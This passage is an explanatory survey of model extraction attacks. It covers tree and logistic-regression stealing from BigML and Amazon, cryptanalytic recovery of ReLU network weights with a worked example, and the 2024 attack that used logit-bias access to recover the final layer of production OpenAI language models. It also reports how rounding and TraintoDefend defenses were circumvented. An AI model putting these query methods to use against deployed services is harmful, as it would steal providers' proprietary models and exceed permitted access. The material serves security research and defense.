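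For a tree with m leaves, the number of queries in the basic attack grows at most in proportion to

m · (d_cat·k + d_cont·m·log₂(r/ε)),

where d_cat is the number of categorical features, each with k possible values, d_cont is the number of numeric features, each with a range of length r, and ε is the precision of the search. The attacker explores each leaf once and tests every feature there. A categorical feature takes k queries, and a numeric one has at most m thresholds, each of which takes log₂(r/ε) halvings. With ε = 0.001, the example tree has a bound of roughly 640 queries, far more than it would need, since Size has only two thresholds. If all features are yes-or-no, the bound is proportional to m·d. The best earlier method, which used labels alone, could take a number of queries exponential in m when the tree was very lopsided.

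Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions of the attack on eight trees that BigML's users had made public. A tree that predicts a US state from tax records had 318 leaves, all with different identifiers. Both versions recovered it perfectly, the basic one with 101,057 queries and the top-down one with 29,609. A tree that predicts how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 different identifiers. The basic attack reached only some of the leaves, and its copy agreed with the target on 92.45% of test data and 86.40% of uniform inputs. The top-down attack used 4,013 queries, and its copy agreed with the target on every input in both sets. Incomplete inputs probably help because the attacker can follow the tree's structure and doesn't have to tell distant leaves apart.

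### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked models running on the actual services. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and used only the ordinary query interfaces. In February 2016, they told the affected companies about the results.

Tramèr and colleagues set up a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves on BigML and extracted it from a second account. Their top-down attack recovered all the tree's paths with 1,150 queries, while the basic attack needed 1,722. The top-down attack took about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting about half a second for each answer.

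Amazon used logistic regression. For a model of handwritten digits with 64 features and ten classes, Tramèr and colleagues switched off one of Amazon's preprocessing options and solved the equations directly using 650 queries. The attack took 70 seconds and cost $0.07.

By default, however, Amazon transformed the features first. It replaced each categorical feature with a group of yes-or-no features, and it divided the range of each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training examples, with a yes-or-no feature for each bin. To solve for the weights, the attacker has to find the edges of the bins. Line searches can locate them because the score stays constant while a value such as age moves within a bin and changes when it enters the next one. The edges also reveal something about the training data. Amazon treated missing features as zeros, so an input that specifies only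 an age gives an equation with just b and the weight of one bin. With both transformations on, extracting a model that predicts income from the Adult data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

Tramèr and colleagues guessed the details that Amazon had not documented, such as how it handled missing features, and checked each guess by attempting an extraction.

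Google shut down its Prediction API on April 30, 2018. Amazon no longer updates Amazon Machine Learning or accepts new users for it, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, and offers SageMaker AI instead. BigML still operates, and its year-end company post, *2025* (2025), describes its work with businesses and universities.

### Rounding the scores

A provider can withhold the scores, which limits an attacker to the slower label-only methods, or round them. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels with adaptive retraining. One likely reason is that an attacker can collect more equations than unknowns, so the rounding errors partly cancel. A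 score with two decimals can also take up to 101 values, compared with two for a two-class label.

Rounding worked better for some trees, because it gives more leaves the same identifier. It didn't help protect the tax tree or a tree that predicts whether Gmail marks an email as important until the scores were rounded to two decimals. For the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Rounding the confidence scores didn't protect regression trees, which predict a number, because that number identified the leaf.

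Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that it doesn't by itself prevent extraction. For example, a learning algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, but anyone can recover the weights.

### Later attacks on trees

In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) re-ran path-finding on ten trees that they had trained with BigML's default settings. They allowed the attacker only plain predictions, without confidence scores or incomplete inputs, and limited each run to an hour. Path-finding perfectly recovered one regression tree, which had 158 leaves, with 28,088 queries, but ran out of time on the other, which had 235 leaves and 144 features. On the eight classification trees, the copies agreed with the targets on 54% to 95% of the data. Low agreement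 is expected because, without confidence scores, a tree with two classes has only two identifiers for all its leaves. Restoring the confidence scores improved the results, and allowing incomplete inputs improved them further.

Some services now also return counterfactual explanations, which help an attacker. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the one submitted that would have received a different prediction. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. *SoK* covers 13 studies that use various kinds of explanation to extract models.

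Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, reconstruct trees from counterfactuals, the nearest inputs with a different label. Their attack starts by querying the center of the input space. In their two-feature example, the center is (0.5, 0.5) and its counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. One answer thus reveals a threshold that path-finding would have to approach by repeatedly halving an interval. The attacker then divides the space at that threshold and repeats the procedure in each part. If there is no counterfactual within a part, all its inputs have the same label.

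Khouna and colleagues usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to recover a tree completely, though the gap was smaller for large trees on the data sets with the most features. The query counts are not quite comparable, because each counterfactual answer contains much more information than a leaf identifier. The attack also assumes that the service always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region. In the worst case, the attack needs on the order of (n/p)^p queries for n thresholds spread evenly over p features. For 20 thresholds, this is 100 with two features and 1,024 with ten.

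Attackers can also use counterfactuals to copy random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected, without testing it, that such combinations would be harder to extract, and path-finding does not work on them. Khouna and colleagues recovered forests of 100 trees, with almost 7,000 nodes in total, using about 130 queries on average. The data set had only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so the forests' combined predictions were much simpler than one would expect from the number of nodes.

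## What did the cryptanalysis of neural networks take from these attacks?

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers. A cipher uses a public procedure and a secret key to turn a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees their ciphertexts and tries to work out the key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argue that model extraction is the same kind of problem, with inputs as plaintexts, outputs as ciphertexts and the parameters as the key. They write that it would be "deeply surprising" if neural networks withstood such attacks, since nobody designs them to do so and cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that could.

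This argument applies to typical networks, but some networks are hard to extract. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that have one hidden layer of 3k units and output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each feature can take p values, extraction takes on the order of p^k queries. With 8-bit pixels and 12 hidden units (k = 4), that is about 4 billion. The attacker is again searching for Angluin's single hidden string, so any efficient attack has to assume that the target is not such a network.

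Carlini and colleagues concede three differences from ordinary cryptanalysis. Breaking a cipher can mean something weaker than finding the key, such as distinguishing its output from random data, but someone extracting a model wants the parameters. A network also turns many numbers into few, which makes it more like a message authentication code, a keyed function that reduces a message to a short tag, than a cipher. The comparison is imperfect because two messages with the same tag should be hard to find, while a classifier is supposed to give many inputs the same answer. The most important difference in practice is that ciphers compute exactly on finite sets of values, while networks compute with rounded real numbers, so the attacker's measurements contain errors.

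Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each), can submit any real numbers as inputs, and sees the network's raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic to about 16 significant digits. They also assume that all hidden units are ReLUs, and they consider only this assumption fundamental.

Much of the attack resembles those of 2005 and 2016. The attacker chooses every input, tries to keep the number of queries down, searches for points where the model's behavior changes, and solves linear equations. Carlini and colleagues treat a linear function as a "zero-deep" network and extract it by solving linear equations, as Tramèr and colleagues did. The earlier papers had no way to recover a hidden layer without training. Tramèr and colleagues fitted the hidden layer by minimizing a loss, which can stop at a local minimum.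 Theory also suggests that training is poorly suited to copying deep networks exactly. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth to copy deep networks with random weights.

### Recovering one hidden unit

A ReLU bends at zero, and the bend shows up in the network's output. Suppose the target has two features and one hidden unit:

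f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The expression after the comma is 0 at (0.5, 0). This input is a critical point, where a unit switches between off and on, which changes the slope of the output. An attacker who knows only that the network has one hidden ReLU can proceed as follows.

1. Find a critical point. Along the line x₂ = 0, the output has slope 0 near x₁ = 0 and slope 6 near x₁ = 1, so the unit must switch somewhere in between. Repeated halving would find the place, as in 2005, but numerical outputs allow a shortcut. The two straight pieces, f = 0 and f = 6x₁ − 3, meet at x₁ = 0.5. A query there confirms that the output is 0. Any other value would mean that the interval contains more than one bend, and the attacker would search smaller intervals.
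2. Measure the bend along each feature. At (0.5, 0) the slope along x₁ changes from 0 to 6, and the slope along x₂ changes from −3 to 0. The changes are 6 and 3, so the first weight is twice as large as the second, ignoring signs.
3. Compare the signs with a diagonal probe, which raises both features together. The slope now changes by 3. If the weights had the same sign, the changes would add up to 9. They partly cancel, so the signs differ, and the weights are proportional to (2, −1).
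4. Find the constant. The sum is zero at (0.5, 0), so with weights (2, −1) the constant is −1.
5. Find the side on which the unit is on. Raising x₁ from 0.5 changes the output and lowering it does not, so the first weight is positive.
6. Solve for the output weight. At (1, 0) the unit's value is 1 and the output is 3, so the output weight is 3.

An attacker who had chosen the weights (1, −0.5) and the constant −0.5 would have found an output weight of 6, and the copy would be functionally equivalent.

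The second step works just as well in a network with many hidden units. Close to one unit's critical point, the other units' contribution has the same slope on both sides, so it cancels when the two slopes are subtracted. The fifth step is harder because moving the input changes the other units' values too. If the layer has no more units than inputs, the attacker can usually solve for an input that changes only the one unit's value.

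### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, a search finds critical points from all of them, mixed together. Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer calculation on every point. Two critical points of the same first-layer unit give the same weights, up to scale, while points from deeper layers give results that almost never match, so the repeated results belong to the first layer. Once the attacker knows that layer, they can compute its output for any input and attack the rest as a smaller network in the same way. The last layer is linear, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

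Deeper layers are harder to extract. The attacker can't set a hidden layer's values freely, and at any input about half of its units are off, which hides the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore has to combine partial results from several critical points. Errors also grow with depth: an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights becomes about 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to ruin the extraction of the third, so Carlini and colleagues refine each layer before extracting the next.

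The biggest obstacle was determining the sign of each unit. When a layer has more units than inputs, their method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n units, which is infeasible beyond a few tens of units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a statistical test. The test nudges the input so that one unit's value changes much more than the others', and checks on which side the output changes more. They recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units in about half an hour on a 256-core computer. *Navigating the Deep* later demonstrated the complete attack on trained deep networks.

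The largest network in the 2020 paper classified images of handwritten digits and had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters. Carlini and colleagues extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output differs from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. The method of Jagielski and colleagues had used fewer queries, about 1.2 million, on a network of this size, but its worst-case error was about 34.

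This is a stronger claim than the agreement rates of 2016, which were measured on samples. If a copy and its target predict the same class for 10,000 random inputs, they could still disagree on around 0.03% of all inputs. Carlini and colleagues instead matched up the units of the two networks, compared the weights, and calculated how far the outputs could differ anywhere in a bounded region. They could do this because they owned the target. The claim also depends on stronger access. Their attacker sees 64-bit outputs, while BigML returned five decimals. The attacker also makes about 30 queries per parameter, compared with about five for the networks of 2016.

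### Who counts as a forerunner?

Jagielski and colleagues sort earlier attacks by goal and method. They class Lowd and Meek's attack as direct recovery of a functionally equivalent model, and list the path-finding attack on trees as functionally equivalent extraction. They class the method in the rest of Tramèr and colleagues' work, including equation-solving, as learning. This fits the neural networks and softmax models, for which the solver minimized a loss, but not binary logistic regression, which took only linear equations.

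Carlini and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that classification, give a different account soon afterwards. They say that they build on four works. The first is the 2016 paper, which they credit with functionally equivalent extraction of "completely linear models". In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed how to recover a network with one hidden layer if the service reveals the slopes of its output. Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the slopes from differences between nearby outputs, and Rolnick and Körding extended extraction to a second hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues do not cite Lowd and Meek, though the two shared authors almost certainly knew their work. The four works all use more informative answers than labels, and Carlini and colleagues say that returning only labels would easily break their attack.

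Other cryptographers start earlier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, date the problem to Baum (1991), who studied how to learn neural networks from examples and queries. That puts the origin in learning theory, alongside Valiant and Angluin, with no attacker or commercial service. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also begin in the early 1990s, with work that includes Fefferman's proof that the outputs of a sigmoid network determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes, though this does not by itself provide a way to find them. They then name Lowd and Meek, followed by the work since 2016. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, call Lowd and Meek's paper the first adversarial reverse-engineering attack on the problem of extracting a deep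 network's weights. This is an overstatement, because Lowd and Meek reconstructed only linear classifiers.

The 2016 paper's influence on the 2020 attack is therefore documented. The resemblance to the 2005 paper is clear, and some later authors acknowledge it, but a citation in an introduction is weak evidence that anyone took the method from that paper.

### Networks that return only labels

Attacks on networks that return only labels most closely resemble Lowd and Meek's. While a linear classifier's boundary is flat, a ReLU network's is made of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a hidden unit switches on or off. By measuring the directions of the two pieces at many bends, an attacker can work out the hidden units' weights. The first such attack appeared in 2024 but needed exponential time. In 2025 Carlini and other co-authors presented one that they said runs in polynomial time.

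Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The claim assumes that every unit is on for half of all inputs. But some units are almost always on, so an attacker rarely sees them switch and cannot recover them in the usual way, which disrupts the recovery of later layers. They propose building a copy that is correct as long as these units stay on and the units that are almost always off stay off. If there are 20 units of either kind and each departs from its usual state on at most 0.01% of inputs, the copy is correct on at least 99.8% of inputs. They stress that their attack and the one they criticize are both theoretical, because both assume error-free measurements.

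How much this matters depends on how common such units are. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on units in their networks only before training. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, tested a trained network with 512 units in the relevant layers and seem to have set aside only two as always on or always off. Such units may therefore be rare in trained networks, but the objection to the proof still holds, because missing a few units can make the recovery of all later layers fail.

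Running time was a more immediate problem. The 2025 attack has to determine which bends belong to the same unit, a step left out of its published timings. Chen, Tang and colleagues reformulated the comparison algebraically and cut the time for 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. Using only labels, they recovered the weights of the first two layers of a small digit classifier, up to sign, and those of 26 of the 64 units in the third. The second layer took about 1.8 billion queries. At the minimum price Google charged in 2016, those queries would cost roughly $900,000.

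Ito, Miura and Todo then carried out the whole attack on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. They determined the signs from measurements they already had. Their copies gave the same label as the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues had reached similar agreement by retraining on labels, though on networks with one hidden layer, so the advance was recovering the hidden weights of deeper networks. Ito and colleagues trace this line of research to the 2020 paper, while Chen, Tang and colleagues cite Lowd and Meek.

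Lowd and Meek's observation about scale still applies. An attacker who sees only labels cannot completely recover a network's logits, because multiplying all of them by a positive number, or adding the same function of the input to each, does not change any label.

### Numerical outputs and language models

Researchers who assume that the attacker sees numerical outputs have been removing the conditions that the 2020 attack required. Chen, Dong and colleagues extracted networks of PReLUs, which pass negative values on at a reduced slope instead of blocking them. The earlier test for signs fails on these networks because the output changes on both sides of the critical point, so they recovered the sign and the slope together. They also needed only the probabilities of the top few classes.

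PReLUs are still piecewise linear, with a bend where the straight pieces meet. Carlini and colleagues had written that any activation that is not piecewise linear would prevent their attack. In 2026, Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud released a paper on extracting deep networks with non-linear activations. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, also from 2026, studies smooth units in parts of transformers, the networks behind language models.

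The attacker no longer needs to know the architecture of a ReLU network either. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the width of a layer and check the guess against the weights the attack recovers. If the layer has 16 units and the guess is 20, the weights recovered for the next layer end in four zeros. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, do the same for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to each patch of an image. The positions of the non-zero weights reveal the size and spacing of the patches. They recovered the exact architecture of every convolutional network they tested, whether it returned numbers or labels.

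Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why the layer-by-layer attack doesn't work on commercial language models. These models take words or word fragments (tokens) as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. They are also orders of magnitude larger than the networks attacked earlier, contain components the attack can't handle, and return outputs of limited precision. The 2024 attack starts from the output end and recovers only the last layer.

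That layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which is much larger than h. If h is 2,048 and there are 100,000 tokens, each answer is a list of 100,000 logits, but every list is a linear combination of the matrix's 2,048 columns. After 2,048 independent answers, every further answer is a combination of those already seen. An attacker can therefore find h by counting the independent answers, which also determine the matrix up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. The attack applies the kind of linear algebra used in 2016 to one layer of a much larger model.

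The services returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Together, these were enough to reconstruct the full lists of logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada (internal width 1,024) and babbage (2,048), for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

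### Defenses

Withholding numbers does increase the number of queries needed for extraction. *HE-OFT* (2026), on adapting models to encrypted data, gives figures for a linear layer with 768 features that the attacker can compute. Recovering the layer takes 769 answers if they contain logits and between 12,000 and 200,000 if they contain only labels. Giving wrong labels at random adds limited protection. If the service does so with probability ρ, the number of queries grows by at most a factor of 8/(1 − 2ρ)², times a logarithm. For ρ = 0.1, the first factor is 12.5, and honest users would get a wrong answer one time in ten.

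Rounding the outputs protects against the 2020 attack as published. In the example above, a step of 10⁻⁷ along x₁ changes the output by at most 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is lost when the service rounds to five decimals. But according to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Noman and colleagues found in 2026 that an attacker who adapts to the rounding can still recover models. This doesn't show that rounding is useless at every precision, but it fits the 2016 experiment, in which rounding made the copies less accurate without preventing extraction.

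A provider can also change how it trains the model. TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu published in 2025, encourages hidden units to learn similar weights, which makes them harder for an attacker to tell apart. Existing attacks did not succeed against the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues found that the measurements still contained the information needed to recover the weights, but the existing attack had sorted the measurements incorrectly. After they changed the sorting, recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to sign and scale, rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested. The networks were small and returned full numerical outputs, and Wu and colleagues did not test the defense together with rounding or query limits.
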